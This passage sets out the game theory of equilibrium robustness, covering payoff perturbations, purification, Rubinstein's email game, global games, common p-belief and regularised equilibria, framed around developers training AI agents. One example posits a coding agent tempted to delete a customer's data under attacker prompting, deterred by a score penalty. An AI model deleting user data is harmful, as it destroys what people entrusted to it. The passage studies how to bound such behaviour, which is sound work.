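When payoffs change slightly, the strategies in a strict equilibrium remain an equilibrium. Suppose any player who switches alone to another action loses at least m. If each payoff changes by at most h, the payoff from staying falls by at most h and the payoff from switching rises by at most h. Switching therefore loses at least m − 2h, so the profile remains an equilibrium if h is at most m/2, and a strict one if h is less than m/2.

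In the inspection game's equilibrium, the company never inspects and the contractor works carefully, but the contractor's margin is only 0.01. The equilibrium is sure to hold if each payoff is wrong by at most 0.005. If careful work were really worth 0.994 to the contractor instead of 1.00, and cutting corners 0.996 instead of 0.99, the contractor would cut corners.

A large margin doesn't make an equilibrium desirable. In the coordination game, (A, A) and (B, B) remain equilibria under payoff errors of up to 50.5 because both players lose 100 if they mismatch.

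### Why mixed equilibria move

A player who mixes between two actions in equilibrium must be indifferent between them, so a tiny change in payoffs can make the player prefer one. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a penny from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

Suppose a sponsor pays player 1 an extra x pennies whenever both coins show heads. If player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1 expects (1 + x)q − (1 − q) from heads and (1 − q) − q from tails. These are equal when q = 2/(4 + x). With x = 0.1, player 2 shows heads 48.8% of the time, and with x = 4, only 25%. Player 1, who receives the bonus, still shows heads half the time, because player 2's payoffs haven't changed and only an even mixture keeps player 2 indifferent. (If player 2 had to pay the bonus,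 both players would show heads with probability 2/(4 + x).)

Here the mixture moves only slightly because the bonus is small relative to the stakes. If the players were competing for a hundredth of a penny, the same bonus of 0.1 would reduce player 2's probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/7.

In the vault game, the owner might try to make the guard watch vault A more often by fining him three bars whenever the burglar empties it. The guard then loses 6 instead of 3 when he watches B and the burglar enters A. In the new equilibrium, the burglar enters A with probability 1/7 instead of 1/4, but the guard still watches A with probability 3/4. The burglar still takes 0.75 bars a night on average, so the fine doesn't protect any gold. Similarly, when a developer changes only one model's reward in a game with a mixed equilibrium, the opponent's mixture can change instead of that model's.

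### Essential equilibria and purification

Wu Wen-tsün and Jiang Jia-he introduced a formal test for fragile equilibria in 1962. They called an equilibrium essential if every game with sufficiently similar payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. Strict equilibria are essential, and so is the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, which moves only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. (B, B) is not essential in the game where only (A, A) gives a positive payoff.

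*Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* (2000) builds on their work and shows that most games are essential or weakly essential, in the technical sense that, roughly, the exceptions form a negligible set among all possible payoffs. But games that people design can easily be exceptions. In the market example, the established firm's two plans have the same payoff if the new firm stays out. Adding a tiny amount to the payoff for planning to share makes that plan better whatever the new firm does, and the equilibrium with the price-war threat disappears.

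Some games have no essential equilibrium. In Candogan and colleagues' game with θ = 0, player 2 chooses B in every equilibrium, and player 1 can choose A with any probability from 0 to 2/3. If θ is slightly positive, the only equilibrium is one where player 1 never chooses A, and if θ is slightly negative, the only equilibrium is one where player 1 chooses A with probability close to 2/3. No equilibrium of the original game is therefore close to an equilibrium in both of the changed games.

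John Harsanyi's purification theorem of 1973 shows how small payoff variations can also explain mixed strategies. In matching pennies, suppose each player's payoff from heads includes a private bonus, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Each player shows heads when the bonus is positive and tails when it is negative. To each player, the opponent therefore appears to show heads half the time, so the two actions are equally good apart from the bonus. Neither player tosses a coin, but each is as unpredictable to the other as in the mixed equilibrium. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, every equilibrium is the limit of equilibria of this kind as the private variations shrink.

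The outcome (B, B) in the first table fails this test. If choosing A carries the same kind of bonus, each player prefers A at least half the time, even against an opponent who always chooses B. Once both players choose A that often, A has a much higher payoff than B, so they always choose it.

However, purification doesn't help choose between robust equilibria. In the coordination game, (A, A), (B, B) and the equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly all pass.

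### Stable sets of equilibria

Because a game may have no single equilibrium that is robust, Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, consider sets of equilibria. The equilibria of a finite game form a finite number of connected pieces. Kohlberg and Mertens show that at least one piece is robust, meaning that every game with slightly different payoffs has an equilibrium near it. In Candogan and colleagues' game with θ = 0, all the equilibria form one piece, and after any small change in θ, the game still has an equilibrium near some part of that piece.

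Kohlberg and Mertens also say that a stable solution should make sense when reasoning backwards from the end of the game, should still work after removing dominated strategies (those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse), and should not depend on irrelevant details of how the game is written down. *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Hillas, 1990) gives a definition that satisfies all their requirements by considering small changes in the players' best responses instead of in their payoffs or strategies. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) describes a later definition by Mertens under which every game has a stable set, and every stable set contains a sequential equilibrium.

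A robust set can still include very different behaviour. In the game with θ = 0, player 1 may choose A with a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and player 2's payoff ranges from 2 down to 2/3. Robustness guarantees only that a slightly different game has an equilibrium near the set.

Robustness also depends on which changes one considers. Van Damme discusses a 1988 theorem by Drew Fudenberg and co-authors, which shows that a small chance of different payoffs can restore equilibria that subgame perfection rules out. In the market example, suppose there is a 1% chance that a price war would pay each firm 5, and only the new firm knows whether it would. The new firm enters only if it would. The established firm therefore takes entry as a sign that a price war would pay 5, and starts one because sharing the market would pay it only 4. In the ordinary case, the new firm stays out to avoid losing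 2. The threat of a price war is now part of a strict equilibrium, and remains so however small the chance is. This works because the new firm knows more about the established firm's payoffs than the established firm does.

### Approximate equilibria of slightly different games

*Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) proves that every equilibrium of a game has an approximate equilibrium near it in any slightly changed version of the game. If a sequence of changed games approaches the original game, then for each equilibrium of the original, the changed games have ε-equilibria that approach it as ε shrinks to zero.

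When everyone knows the payoffs, the 2h bound is enough to show this, because the original equilibrium is a 2h-equilibrium of any game whose payoffs differ by at most h. In the first table, for example, (B, B) is an η-equilibrium after the payoff from choosing A alone becomes η. Jackson and colleagues' theorem also covers games in which players have private information, but there ε limits only the ex ante gap. If the players' beliefs also converge in a strong enough sense, the conditional gap is at most ε for almost all the information a player might receive.

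Methods that select equilibria by considering slightly different games therefore rely on players responding exactly. An economist's blog post, *Can we use epsilon equilibrium as a refinement tool?*, applies this to trembling-hand perfection, which no longer excludes any equilibrium if payoffs also change slightly along with the trembles. The post also points out that the approximate equilibria can only converge to an equilibrium of the original game, so the method doesn't add new candidates either.

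The theorem lets ε depend on the size of the payoff change, and it doesn't apply if ε is much smaller than that change. Suppose a player who is alone in choosing A gets 0.01 more than they would from B, and ε is 0.001. The bound ε/d then limits each player's probability of choosing B to 10%. Against an opponent who chooses A at least 90% of the time, B pays at least 0.9 less than A, which lowers the limit to about 0.1%. A developer can rule out (B, B) in this way only if they know that A is better by a definite amount and train the agents until ε is well below that amount.

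## Small changes in beliefs

A strict equilibrium survives small changes in payoffs if every player knows the payoffs, knows that the others know them, and so on. Without that shared knowledge, an equilibrium can disappear even when the payoffs are almost certainly unchanged, because each player also has to consider what the others might suspect.

### Two generals and an unreliable line

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Ariel Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which two players' computers automatically confirm each other's messages. In the following version, two generals each decide whether to attack a town or wait. With probability 0.99 the town is weakly defended, and the payoffs are as follows.

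| | General 2 attacks | General 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **General 1 attacks** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **General 1 waits** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

With probability 0.01 the town is strongly defended, in which case a general who attacks loses 2 whatever the other does. Only general 1 learns whether the town is strong or weak. If it is weak, her computer sends a message to general 2's computer, which sends back a confirmation. The computers keep confirming each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the computers send 100 messages on average. Each general then sees how many messages their own computer sent and decides whether to attack.

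If everyone knew that the town was weak, both attacking would be a strict equilibrium, because a general who waited would give up a payoff of 1. Attacking is worthwhile only if the other general attacks with probability at least 2/3, since a 2/3 chance of gaining 1 offsets a 1/3 chance of losing 2. After an exchange of messages, neither general can be 2/3 sure that the other will attack.

1. If the town is strong, general 1 waits.
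2. Suppose general 2 receives no message. Either the town is strong, which has probability 0.01, or it is weak and the first message got lost, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first explanation is slightly more likely, at 50.25%. Attacking therefore pays him at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51, so he waits.
3. Suppose general 1 knows that the town is weak but receives no confirmation. Either her message got lost or the confirmation did, and again the first is slightly more likely because it had to happen first. If her message got lost, general 2 waits, by step 2. Attacking again pays her at most −0.51, so she waits too.
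4. Suppose general 2 receives the first message but nothing after it. There is a 50.25% chance that his confirmation got lost, in which case general 1 waits, by step 3. So he waits as well.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. In the only equilibrium, neither general ever attacks, even after a thousand confirmations.

The generals would do better if neither learned anything about the town. Both attacking would then be an equilibrium, with an average payoff of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 each. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) uses the same pattern of information to show that better-informed players can find it harder to coordinate.

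### Noisy signals of the payoffs

The email game depends on an unusual communication system, but a small error in each player's observation of the payoffs can have the same effect. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies games in which the payoffs are drawn at random and each player observes them with some noise. In its best-known example, two players decide whether to invest. A player who invests gets t if the other also invests and t − 1 if not, and a player who stays out gets 0.

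Suppose both players know that t = 0.4. Then both investing is a strict equilibrium, because each gets 0.4 instead of the 0 from staying out. Both staying out is also a strict equilibrium, because a player who invests alone loses 0.6.

Now suppose each player's only information about t is a private signal, equal to t plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Morris and Shin (2000) prove in *Global Games* that only one strategy survives when we repeatedly eliminate choices that can't be optimal.

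1. A player whose signal is below 0 expects t to be negative, so she stays out even if she is sure that the other will invest.
2. A player with a signal of 0.01 expects t to be 0.01, but there is a 24% chance that the other player's signal is below 0. Investing therefore pays at most 0.01 − 0.24, and she stays out. The same holds for every signal up to about 0.027.
3. Players now know that anyone with a signal below 0.027 stays out, which makes investing unprofitable up to about 0.050. The next round raises the limit to about 0.071.
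4. The limit passes 0.4 after about 40 rounds and keeps rising towards 0.5. A matching argument starts from signals above 1, where investing is always better, and works down to 0.5.

The process stops at 0.5 because a player with that signal thinks the other player's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower. If the other player invests on signals above 0.5 and stays out on signals below it, investing has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as staying out.

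So when t = 0.4, both players see signals close to 0.4 and stay out, although each is practically certain that investing together would give them each about 0.4. More accurate signals don't change the cutoff, although with a standard deviation of 0.001 the elimination takes about ten times as many rounds to reach it. But if both players saw exactly the same signal, they could use any cutoff from 0 to 1 in equilibrium.

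At t = 0.4, investing is worthwhile only if the other player invests with probability at least 0.6, while staying out is best if the other player stays out with probability at least 0.4. Game theorists call the equilibrium that requires less confidence in the other player risk-dominant. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two actions each, vanishing noise of this kind leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Waiting is also risk-dominant for the generals, since it requires a confidence of only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for attacking.

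### Common p-belief

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) identifies the condition missing in these examples as common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on without end. With p = 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

It's easier to check an equivalent condition. An event is p-evident if, whenever it occurs, every player believes with probability at least p that it has occurred. A fact is common p-belief when some p-evident event has occurred in which everyone believes the fact with probability at least p.

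In the email game, no event that implies the town is weak is 2/3-evident. For example, the event that the computers sent at least 50 messages fails because, when they sent exactly 50, one general can't tell whether the number was 49 or 50 and thinks 49 slightly more likely. The same problem arises in global games. When both signals are above 0.3, a player whose own signal is barely above 0.3 believes with a probability of only about 1/2 that the other's is too.

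Suppose instead that a mediator learns that the town is weak and sends one message to each general. Each message again has a 1% chance of being lost. A general who receives the message is 99% sure that the other did too. The event that both received it is 0.99-evident, so both can attack in equilibrium, and they do so 97% of the time. The 2003 paper *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* studies such a mediator and finds that coordination is possible as long as messages fail rarely enough.

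The general result covers any strict equilibrium. Suppose that following the equilibrium earns a player at least m more than any alternative when all the others follow it, and at most L less than the best alternative when someone else doesn't. Then following it is optimal for a player who believes with probability at least p = L/(m + L) that all the others will. For the generals, m is 1 and L is 2, so p is 2/3. If it is common p-belief that the payoffs are those of the original game, we can construct an equilibrium in three steps.

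1. Take a p-evident event in which the players know that their payoffs are the original ones, and require them to follow the original equilibrium whenever they believe with probability at least p that this event has occurred.
2. Let them play an equilibrium of the remaining game everywhere else.
3. Whenever the requirement applies, a player believes with probability at least p that the others are following the original equilibrium too. Following it is then optimal, so the requirement can be dropped.

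If an equilibrium isn't strict, the original strategies remain only an approximate equilibrium after a small change in beliefs. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a player believes with probability 0.99 that the others are following the equilibrium. The player can then gain at most 0.01 in expectation by deviating, because deviating gains nothing if the others are following the equilibrium and at most 1 if they aren't. With enough common belief, the conditional gap is therefore small too, except in unlikely situations.

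This explains how an equilibrium can survive payoff errors and still be vulnerable to tiny doubts. The bound for payoff errors assumes that everyone knows the new payoffs. In the email game, the payoffs are the original ones 99% of the time, but it is never common 2/3-belief that they are. Kajii and Morris's *Payoff Continuity in Incomplete Information Games* shows that common belief also matters when comparing two patterns of information. To be strategically similar, the patterns must assign similar probabilities to all events, and it must usually be approximate common knowledge that the players' beliefs are similar under both.

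Morris constructs cases in which every statement in an infinite chain of "I believe that you believe" is very probable, yet the event is never common belief, even at a level just above 1/2. This can happen because a player can consider each of 100 statements 99% likely and still doubt that all 100 are true.

### Attacking against one's own interest

Strategies can form an ex ante ε-equilibrium despite these doubts because the doubts rarely matter. Suppose general 1 attacks whenever the town is weak, and general 2 attacks whenever he has received at least one message. They attack together 98% of the time, and their average payoffs are about 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0 in the exact equilibrium.

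General 2 can't improve on this strategy. General 1 could do better only when she knows that the town is weak but receives no confirmation. That happens about 2% of the time, and waiting would then raise her expected payoff by 0.51. Her ex ante gap is therefore 0.0197 × 0.51, or about 0.01. The pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium with ε ≈ 0.01, although she attacks in a situation where she expects to lose.

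In the investment game, the ex ante gap can be smaller still. Suppose t is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 2, and both players invest whenever their signal is above 0.3. A player with a signal just above 0.3 loses about 0.2 on average by investing. But investing is a mistake only for signals between 0.3 and about 0.307, so the ex ante gap is less than 0.0003. When t is 0.4, the players almost always invest in this approximate equilibrium but almost never in the exact one.

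Morris also considers what happens if players keep revising their strategies to best responses. Starting from the strategies above, general 1 stops attacking when she receives no confirmation. General 2 then stops attacking when he has received only one message, and so on. Each revision eliminates at most about 2% of the joint attacks. After 100 revisions, 50 by each general, they still attack together 36% of the time, and neither general gains more than 0.01 from any single revision. If training stopped whenever the available gain was 0.01 or less, the generals would never start revising. Morris doesn't consider this an especially compelling model of learning, but it shows that a dynamic process can depend on long chains of beliefs that the players never work out themselves.

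### Equilibria that resist every small doubt

Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, call an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs are almost always the original ones has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. This must hold however the players' doubts are arranged, even if payoffs are completely different in the rare exceptions.

In the 1995 version of the paper, Kajii and Morris show that almost every game with two players and two actions each has exactly one robust equilibrium. If the game has two pure equilibria, the risk-dominant one is robust, such as waiting or staying out. If it has only a mixed equilibrium, as in the vault game, that equilibrium is robust.

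For larger games, they give a sufficient condition. Suppose each player i's equilibrium action is optimal whenever that player believes with probability at least pᵢ that all the others will follow the equilibrium. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the equilibrium is robust. Waiting meets the condition for the generals, because 1/3 + 1/3 is less than 1, but attacking doesn't, because 2/3 + 2/3 is more than 1.

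The proof uses a lower bound on the probability of common belief. Suppose that, with probability 1 − η, both players know that their own payoffs are the original ones. If r is less than 1/2, this event is common r-belief with probability at least 1 − η(1 − r)/(1 − 2r). For waiting, r is 1/3, so the bound is 1 − 2η. If η is 1%, there is therefore always an equilibrium in which both generals wait at least 98% of the time, whatever they know about each other. No such bound exists when r is 1/2 or more, which is why attacking can unravel completely.

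The condition becomes very hard to meet as the number of players grows. With ten players who all need the same level of confidence, each player's action must be optimal even if they think there is slightly less than a 10% chance that the other nine will all follow the equilibrium. Other conditions are also sufficient. Morris and Shin report that, under a slightly weaker definition of robustness, the outcome that uniquely maximises the potential in a potential game is robust.

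Some games have only one equilibrium, which is strict but not robust. In Kajii and Morris's example, three players sit in a circle and each chooses heads, tails or a safe option that pays 1/4. A player who chooses heads or tails wins 1 if a particular neighbour chooses the opposite side, loses 1 if the neighbour chooses the same side, and gets 0 if the neighbour plays safe. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe.

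Any chance that one player is committed to heads, however small, can be enough to stop everyone from ever playing safe. A neighbour who considers this commitment likely enough chooses tails, the next player responds with heads, and so on. A player who believes with probability q that the neighbour will choose heads expects at least q − (1 − q) from tails, which is more than 1/4 if q is above 5/8. With three players, information can be arranged so that each one has this much confidence in the previous step.

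These results depend on allowing very rich patterns of information. Kajii and Morris show that all strict equilibria are robust if we consider only information with a limited number of possible states, or only signals that are independent across players. For example, if the generals' computers stopped after the first message, general 1 would be 99% sure that it had arrived, and both could attack. *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, Kajii and Morris's 2019 survey of this literature, explains that independent signals make strict equilibria robust because they lead to approximate common knowledge.

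### Choosing beliefs to select an outcome

In 2007, Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved a broader result about rationalisable actions, which are those that survive the repeated elimination of actions that are never a best response. They assumed that, for every action, some possible payoffs make it the best choice whatever others do. Under this assumption, a slight change in a player's beliefs can make any one of the player's rationalisable actions the only rationalisable one. The new beliefs can be as close as we like to the original ones up to any chosen level, such as the 20th, where the first level is what the player believes about the payoffs, the second is what the player believes others believe, and so on.

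If everyone knows that the town is weak, attacking and waiting are both rationalisable. The email game selects waiting, but different doubts select attacking. Suppose both generals know that the town is weak, but with probability 4/7 general 1 has secret orders to attack whatever happens. If she has no secret orders, the computers exchange messages as before, but each message gets lost with probability 4/7.

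If general 2 receives no message, he thinks it 70% likely that general 1 has orders to attack. His expected payoff from attacking is at least 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, so he attacks. If general 1 has no orders and receives no confirmation, she thinks it 70% likely that her message got lost, in which case general 2 attacks, so she attacks too. The same argument applies after any number of messages. After a long exchange, the generals' beliefs match common knowledge that the town is weak and that there are no orders up to many levels, as in the email game, but here they always attack.

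This doesn't contradict the robustness of waiting, because Kajii and Morris require the payoffs to be the original ones almost all the time. Here general 1 has orders more than half the time, and the probability that the computers send 20 or more messages is only about 4 in 100 million. Weinstein and Yildiz instead compare the beliefs players hold in a particular situation, however unlikely that situation was at the start. By their standard, anyone who knows the players' beliefs only up to some finite level can't confidently rule out any rationalisable action, and choosing a stricter kind of equilibrium doesn't help.

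### Are these beliefs contrived?

Real generals would very likely attack after 50 confirmations. People seldom reason through that many steps, and a general who expects the other to stop reasoning after a few steps should attack once enough messages have arrived. Some of the theoretical constructions are also unrealistically large. Morris's example uses about 5 × 10^13213 states to separate chains of belief at a level of 0.999 from common belief at 0.501, although he doesn't claim that so many are necessary.

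The email result doesn't depend on every detail of Rubinstein's story. *Faulty Communication* finds that it also holds with more realistic timing of messages and with more than two players who meet in smaller groups, and that it may hold when players choose whether to communicate. The mediator example shows, however, that changing who receives which message can restore coordination.

Global games are less vulnerable to the objection, since people often have slightly different estimates of the same quantity. They also don't require players to reason through 40 rounds. Morris and Shin show that players reach the same decision if each treats every proportion of others investing as equally likely and chooses the best response. They also describe a version without uncertainty, in which players are spread along a line and each one's payoff from investing depends on their own location and on how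 many of their neighbours invest. Players below 1/2 still stay out, because those below 0 don't invest, which deters their neighbours, who in turn deter theirs.

The more serious objection is that players often share information. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* discusses the criticism that economic activity produces public signals, such as market prices, which people can use to coordinate. If public information is accurate enough compared with private signals, several equilibria can return. David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner show that in games with more players or actions, the selected outcome may also depend on the exact distribution of the noise, in which case knowing that the noise is small is not enough to predict what the players will do.

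In *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, Harrison describes the experimental support for global games as strong and cites studies from 2009 and 2014. In an earlier experiment, published in 2004, Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels compared private signals with public information about the payoffs. Most participants used cutoffs in both conditions, even though the theory allows many equilibria when the information is public. Cutoffs may therefore describe how people handle uncertainty about one another even when it doesn't come from noisy signals.

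## When an approximate equilibrium does fix behaviour

In some kinds of game, a small incentive gap means that the players behave much as they would in an exact equilibrium. Each kind has a bound on how far their behaviour can be from such an equilibrium. Every bound contains a number that depends on the game, and a developer can't use the bound without knowing that number.

The usual measure of distance between two mixed strategies is variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each action. If it is 0.05, no action's probability differs by more than 0.05. The distance between two strategy profiles is the largest variation distance between any one player's strategies in the two profiles.

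### Dominant actions and strict equilibria

Suppose each player has one action that is better than every alternative by at least d, whatever the others do. By the ε/d bound, each player in an ε-equilibrium takes all other actions with a total probability of at most ε/d, so every ε-equilibrium lies within ε/d of the only exact one. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* gives an example that reaches this bound, in which both players have two actions and the second always has a payoff d lower than the first. If ε = 0.01, both players can take the worse action 20% of the time when d = 0.05, but only 2% of the time when d = 0.5. In a well-supported ε-equilibrium with ε below d, they never take it.

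The developer needs to know the margin d, which has to hold against every opponent. The easiest way to ensure this is to choose the payoffs. Suppose a coding agent can gain at most 0.1 by deleting a customer's data, and the developer deducts 0.5 from its score whenever it does. The margin is then at least 0.4 whatever an attacker writes in the prompt, and an ε of 0.01 limits deletions to 2.5% of tasks. This assumes that the developer detects every deletion.

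A strict equilibrium gives a weaker result, because its margins hold only while the other players follow it. Suppose both generals in the email game know that the town is weakly defended, so both attacking is a strict equilibrium. If each attacks with probability at least 5/6, the expected payoff from attacking is at least 5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 2 = 0.5 higher than from waiting. In any ε-equilibrium that meets this condition with ε = 0.01, each general therefore waits with probability at most 0.01/0.5 = 2%.

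More generally, suppose each of two players loses at least m by deviating alone, and loses at most L by following the equilibrium when the other deviates. If each deviates with probability at most m/(2(m + L)), then each deviates with probability at most 2ε/m. So when the gap is small, a rough observation of the agents' behaviour can support a much more precise conclusion. Without that observation, a small gap doesn't exclude the equilibrium in which both generals wait.

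### Two-player zero-sum games

In the vault game, the guard's equilibrium probability of watching A is 3/4. His exploitability rises by 0.01 bars for each percentage point above that and by 0.03 bars for each point below it. The burglar's equilibrium probability of entering A is 1/4, and his exploitability rises at the same rates above and below it. So a player whose exploitability is 0.05 bars is within 0.05 of his equilibrium probability.

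Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a similar property. A strategy's payoff against each fixed action of the opponent changes linearly with its probabilities, so its worst-case payoff is the lowest of a finite number of linear functions. Exploitability is therefore zero at the equilibrium strategies and rises from there with at least some minimum slope. This gives

distance to the nearest equilibrium ≤ κ × NashConv,

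where NashConv is the sum of the two incentive gaps and κ is a constant known as the game's condition measure. Researchers introduced it in 2008 to predict how quickly an algorithm would find an equilibrium.

The constant is finite but can be very large. In the next table, vault A still holds three bars while the amount of gold in vault B shrinks.

| Bars in vault B | Guard watches A | Burglar enters A | κ |
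|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 96.8% | 3.2% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 100 |

In the last row, the burglar enters B 99.7% of the time in equilibrium. But the guard is almost always at A, so the burglar expects only about 0.01 bars from either vault. Because the payoffs are nearly tied, he could do almost the opposite and always enter A, and his exploitability would be just 0.01 bars.

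Mordukhovich, Peña and Roshchina (2010) prove an exact formula for κ in *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm*. They use straight-line distance, which multiplies the constants in the table by √2. The formula shows how the payoffs affect κ, but it takes a maximum over all profiles that aren't equilibria, and they warn that evaluating such measures can be as hard as solving the original problem. A developer who could solve the game could compare the agents with its equilibria directly.

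An upper bound on κ is easier to interpret. *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2024) derives one for games with a single equilibrium and no numerical coincidences. The bound is large if the equilibrium uses some action very rarely, if an unused action is almost as good as the ones in use, or if some action's payoffs are nearly a combination of the others'. It also grows with the cube of the number of actions available to the player who has fewer, and with the inverse square of the smallest equilibrium probability. If both players mix over 100 actions, the smallest probability is at most 1/100, so the product of these two factors alone is at least ten billion. The true constant may be far smaller than the bound.

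Anagnostides and Sandholm also show that extreme cases are unusual. If someone adds independent random noise to every entry in the payoff table, then with high probability, the distance from any profile with a NashConv of ε to the equilibrium is at most ε times a polynomial that depends on the number of actions and how small the noise is. Most designed games don't have noise of this kind. In poker, for example, a single rule determines the payoffs of many pairs of strategies. Anagnostides and Sandholm leave sequential games to future work.

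For a small game, a developer can calculate bounds on the behaviour that matters directly, without using κ. A strategy has an exploitability of at most ε if and only if it meets one linear condition for each of the opponent's actions. Linear programming can therefore find the lowest and highest probability that any such strategy gives to a particular action. In the vault game, a guard with an exploitability of at most 0.05 must watch A with a probability between about 0.73 and 0.80.

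Even a small κ limits only the agent's distance to the nearest equilibrium. Kuhn poker has a family of equilibria in which the first player bluffs with anywhere from none to a third of her jacks, and the agent could be near any of them.

### Games with a penalty for leaving a reference strategy

A developer can make the equilibrium unique by changing the game. In a regularised game, each player receives the ordinary payoff minus w × KL(σᵢ‖ρᵢ). Here ρᵢ is a fixed reference strategy that gives every action a positive probability, and w is the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(σᵢ(a)/ρᵢ(a)) when the action a is drawn from σᵢ. It is zero when the two strategies are the same and positive otherwise. If the reference strategy gives every action equal probability, the penalty amounts to a reward for randomness, or entropy.

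Suppose the ordinary payoffs are zero-sum, and let σ* be an equilibrium of the regularised game. We can bound the distance from σ* in four steps.

1. Against σ*₂, player 1's best response gives each action a a probability proportional to ρ₁(a) × e^(u(a)/w), where u(a) is the action's ordinary payoff. This is σ*₁. Substituting it into the payoff formula shows that any other strategy σ₁ earns less than σ*₁ by exactly w × KL(σ₁‖σ*₁).
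2. In the same way, player 2 loses exactly w × KL(σ₂‖σ*₂) by playing σ₂ instead of σ*₂ against σ*₁.
3. Now suppose the players are at (σ₁, σ₂). The sum of their incentive gaps is at least what they would gain in total if each considered switching alone to their part of σ*. Because the ordinary payoffs are zero-sum, the terms for (σ₁, σ₂) cancel, and this total equals the sum of the losses in steps 1 and 2.
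4. So if the gaps add up to ε, each player's KL divergence from σ* is at most ε/w. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits the sum of the differences in probability, known as the L1 distance, to √(2ε/w).

A second equilibrium would have gaps of zero and therefore a divergence of zero from σ*, so σ* is unique. The table gives the bounds for ε = 0.001.

| Weight w | L1 distance at most | Error in any one probability at most |
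|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Because of the square root, halving the distance requires dividing ε by four. When w is 0.01, fixing every probability to within 0.01 requires the gaps to add up to no more than 0.000002.

The bound on KL divergence is stricter for actions that are very rare in the equilibrium. With w = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the divergence is at most 0.01. If a dangerous action occurs once in a million games under σ*, the agent can take it at most about 0.16% of the time, not 7%. The developer can also make such an action rare in σ* by making it rare in the reference. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the action's equilibrium probability is at most e^(1/w) times its reference probability. That factor is about 22,000 for w = 0.1 but almost 500 million for w = 0.05, so a weak penalty offers little protection if the action has a high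 payoff.

The argument also works if only one player is penalised. Steps 1 and 3 still fix that player's strategy, while the opponent's may vary. A developer who trains a model against an attacker could therefore penalise only the model.

In a game with many moves, the penalty usually applies to each decision that arises in play. The bound then limits only an average over play, so it allows almost any behaviour in rare situations, as the ex ante gap does.

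### The equilibrium of a different game

The drawback of this guarantee is that σ* is an equilibrium of the regularised game, not the original one. When the references choose each vault half the time, the vault game has the following regularised equilibria.

| Weight w (bars) | Guard watches A | Burglar enters A | NashConv in the original game (bars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 75.3% | 25.3% | 0.006 |
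| 0.1 | 77.4% | 28.1% | 0.054 |
| 1 | 73.9% | 51.1% | 0.29 |

A larger weight w fixes the players' behaviour more tightly, but around strategies that are easier to exploit. With a uniform reference, each player's incentive gap in the original game is at most w times the natural logarithm of the number of actions. This is about 0.07 bars when w is 0.1.

Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium when the reference is uniform and the probabilities have the exponential form in step 1. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995 to describe people who choose better actions more often but not always. Mistakes become rarer as the payoff they lose grows, which fits how claims in the traveller's dilemma changed with the penalty. The same probabilities arise if each action's payoff includes a private random bonus with a particular distribution, as in Harsanyi's purification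 theorem.

*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) presents magnetic mirror descent, a learning algorithm that finds these equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. It converges linearly, meaning that the error falls by at least a constant factor with each step. The very small ε that the square root requires is therefore not a serious obstacle when the algorithm can calculate payoffs exactly.

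Outside zero-sum games, the terms in step 3 don't cancel, and the regularised game may have several equilibria. In the coordination game where both players lose 100 if they mismatch, a uniform reference makes the equilibrium unique only if w is at least 50.5. At that weight, each player tosses their own coin in equilibrium, so the penalty fixes their behaviour by preventing them from coordinating.

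Regularised self-play resets the reference during training to avoid this drawback. In Leal's experiments, keeping a reference that wasn't an equilibrium left the agents with an exploitability of 0.08 to 0.25, while resetting it usually reduced this almost to zero. But each reset changes the game the bound applies to. After many resets, the agent may be close to an equilibrium of the original game, but the derivation above doesn't determine which one.

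### Games that are stable by assumption

Another approach is to study games in which all approximate equilibria are close together. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, in *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*, call a two-player game (ε, Δ)-approximation stable if it has a Nash equilibrium within distance Δ of every ε-equilibrium. They want to predict how people will play, and calculating one ε-equilibrium doesn't tell us that if the game's ε-equilibria are far apart.

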